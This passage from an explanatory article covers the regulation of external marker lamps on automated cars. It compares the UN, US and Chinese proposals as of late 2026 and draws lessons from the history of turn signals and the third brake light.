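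The working party saw a first full draft in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wanted to finish it without delay, while the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise and suggested consulting the UN's road-safety forum. Under the task force's proposals, each country would decide whether to require or prohibit the lamps, and the car would switch them on or off to match. The lamps could therefore turn off when a car crossed a border, even though the software was still driving, and a pedestrian there might wrongly conclude that a human had taken over.

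The table shows where the three proposals stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | When the lamp would be on | Compulsory? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (NHTSA) | Software is driving and nobody has to watch the road | No | Comment period ended on 25 November |
| United Nations | Software is doing all the driving, in countries that require the lamp | Each country would decide | Task force preparing an official document |
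| China (GB 4785 revision) | Tied to the use of Level 3 or higher automation | Part of a mandatory lighting standard | Comments open until 19 December |

At an October 2025 meeting, the UN working party's chair and several delegations wanted the lamps to be visible from every direction, for pedestrians as well as the police, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR* (2025). Police officers can learn what the lamps mean in training and need to see them only from a patrol car, while pedestrians would have to learn the meaning on the street.

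### Limits on other colours and on projections

Lighting law rules out most of the displays that researchers have tested. Tran and colleagues describe a funnel in which researchers try many designs, companies deploy a few, and regulators permit a minimal set. UN Regulation 149, which covers headlamps and other lamps that light the road, generally requires white light, so a carmaker could not use a headlamp to project a green crossing in front of a pedestrian. Regulators have accepted some projected patterns that help the driver but have been slower to accept projections for other people. In April 2026 the UN working party put off a decision on turn signals that also project onto the road, after representatives of vulnerable road users raised concerns.

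ISO/PAS 23735:2025 gives ergonomic guidance on visual signals from automated vehicles to other road users. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It can help a designer choose a legible signal, but it doesn't override laws on which lamps a vehicle may use.

### How turn signals and brake lights became conventions

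Drivers once signalled a turn by putting an arm out of the window. Many European cars of the 1930s had a *trafficator*, a small lit arm that swung out from the side, and anyone who knew the hand signal could guess its meaning. In 1939 Buick introduced flashing turn signals on its American cars. A flashing lamp doesn't look like an arm, but it kept the mapping, because the right lamp flashes for a right turn.

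People also learn a turn signal easily because the turn follows within seconds. Someone who watches 20 cars signal and turn every day sees the two together more than 7,000 times a year. After enough repetition, even an arbitrary convention seems to need no explanation. A marker lamp is harder to learn because, if the software drives well, nothing distinctive happens after the lamp comes on. A pedestrian could see it every day for a year without working out what it means, so people will have to learn it from the news, driving lessons or one another.

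A signal's value can change as it becomes common, as happened with the third brake light, mounted high in the middle of a car's rear. In American trials during the 1970s and early 1980s, taxis and company cars with the extra lamp had about half as many rear-end crashes in which the car in front was braking. NHTSA made the lamp compulsory on new cars from the 1986 model year. Kahane and Hertz (1998), writing for the agency, found that it reduced all rear impacts by 8.5% in 1987 but by only 4.3% from 1989 onwards. The trials counted a narrower set of crashes, which explains part of the difference, but novelty probably explains some too. The lamp was still worth having because it cost so little. A lamp that marks a car as automated could also lose its effect, or gain one as people learn what it means, so a trial of a few weeks would be a poor basis for a permanent rule.

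A drawback of uniform rules is that they can be hard to change. Europe requires amber turn signals at the rear, while the United States also allows red ones, which are easier to confuse with brake lights. In 2009 NHTSA estimated that amber signals reduced the relevant rear impacts by about 5%, yet red ones are still legal. FMVSS 108 also kept adaptive headlamps, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle someone, off American roads until 2022, years after European drivers had them. A government that fixes the colour and position of a marker lamp now may have the same difficulty changing them later. Waiting is also risky, since carmakers in China took only four years to give turquoise a meaning that regulators now have to undo.
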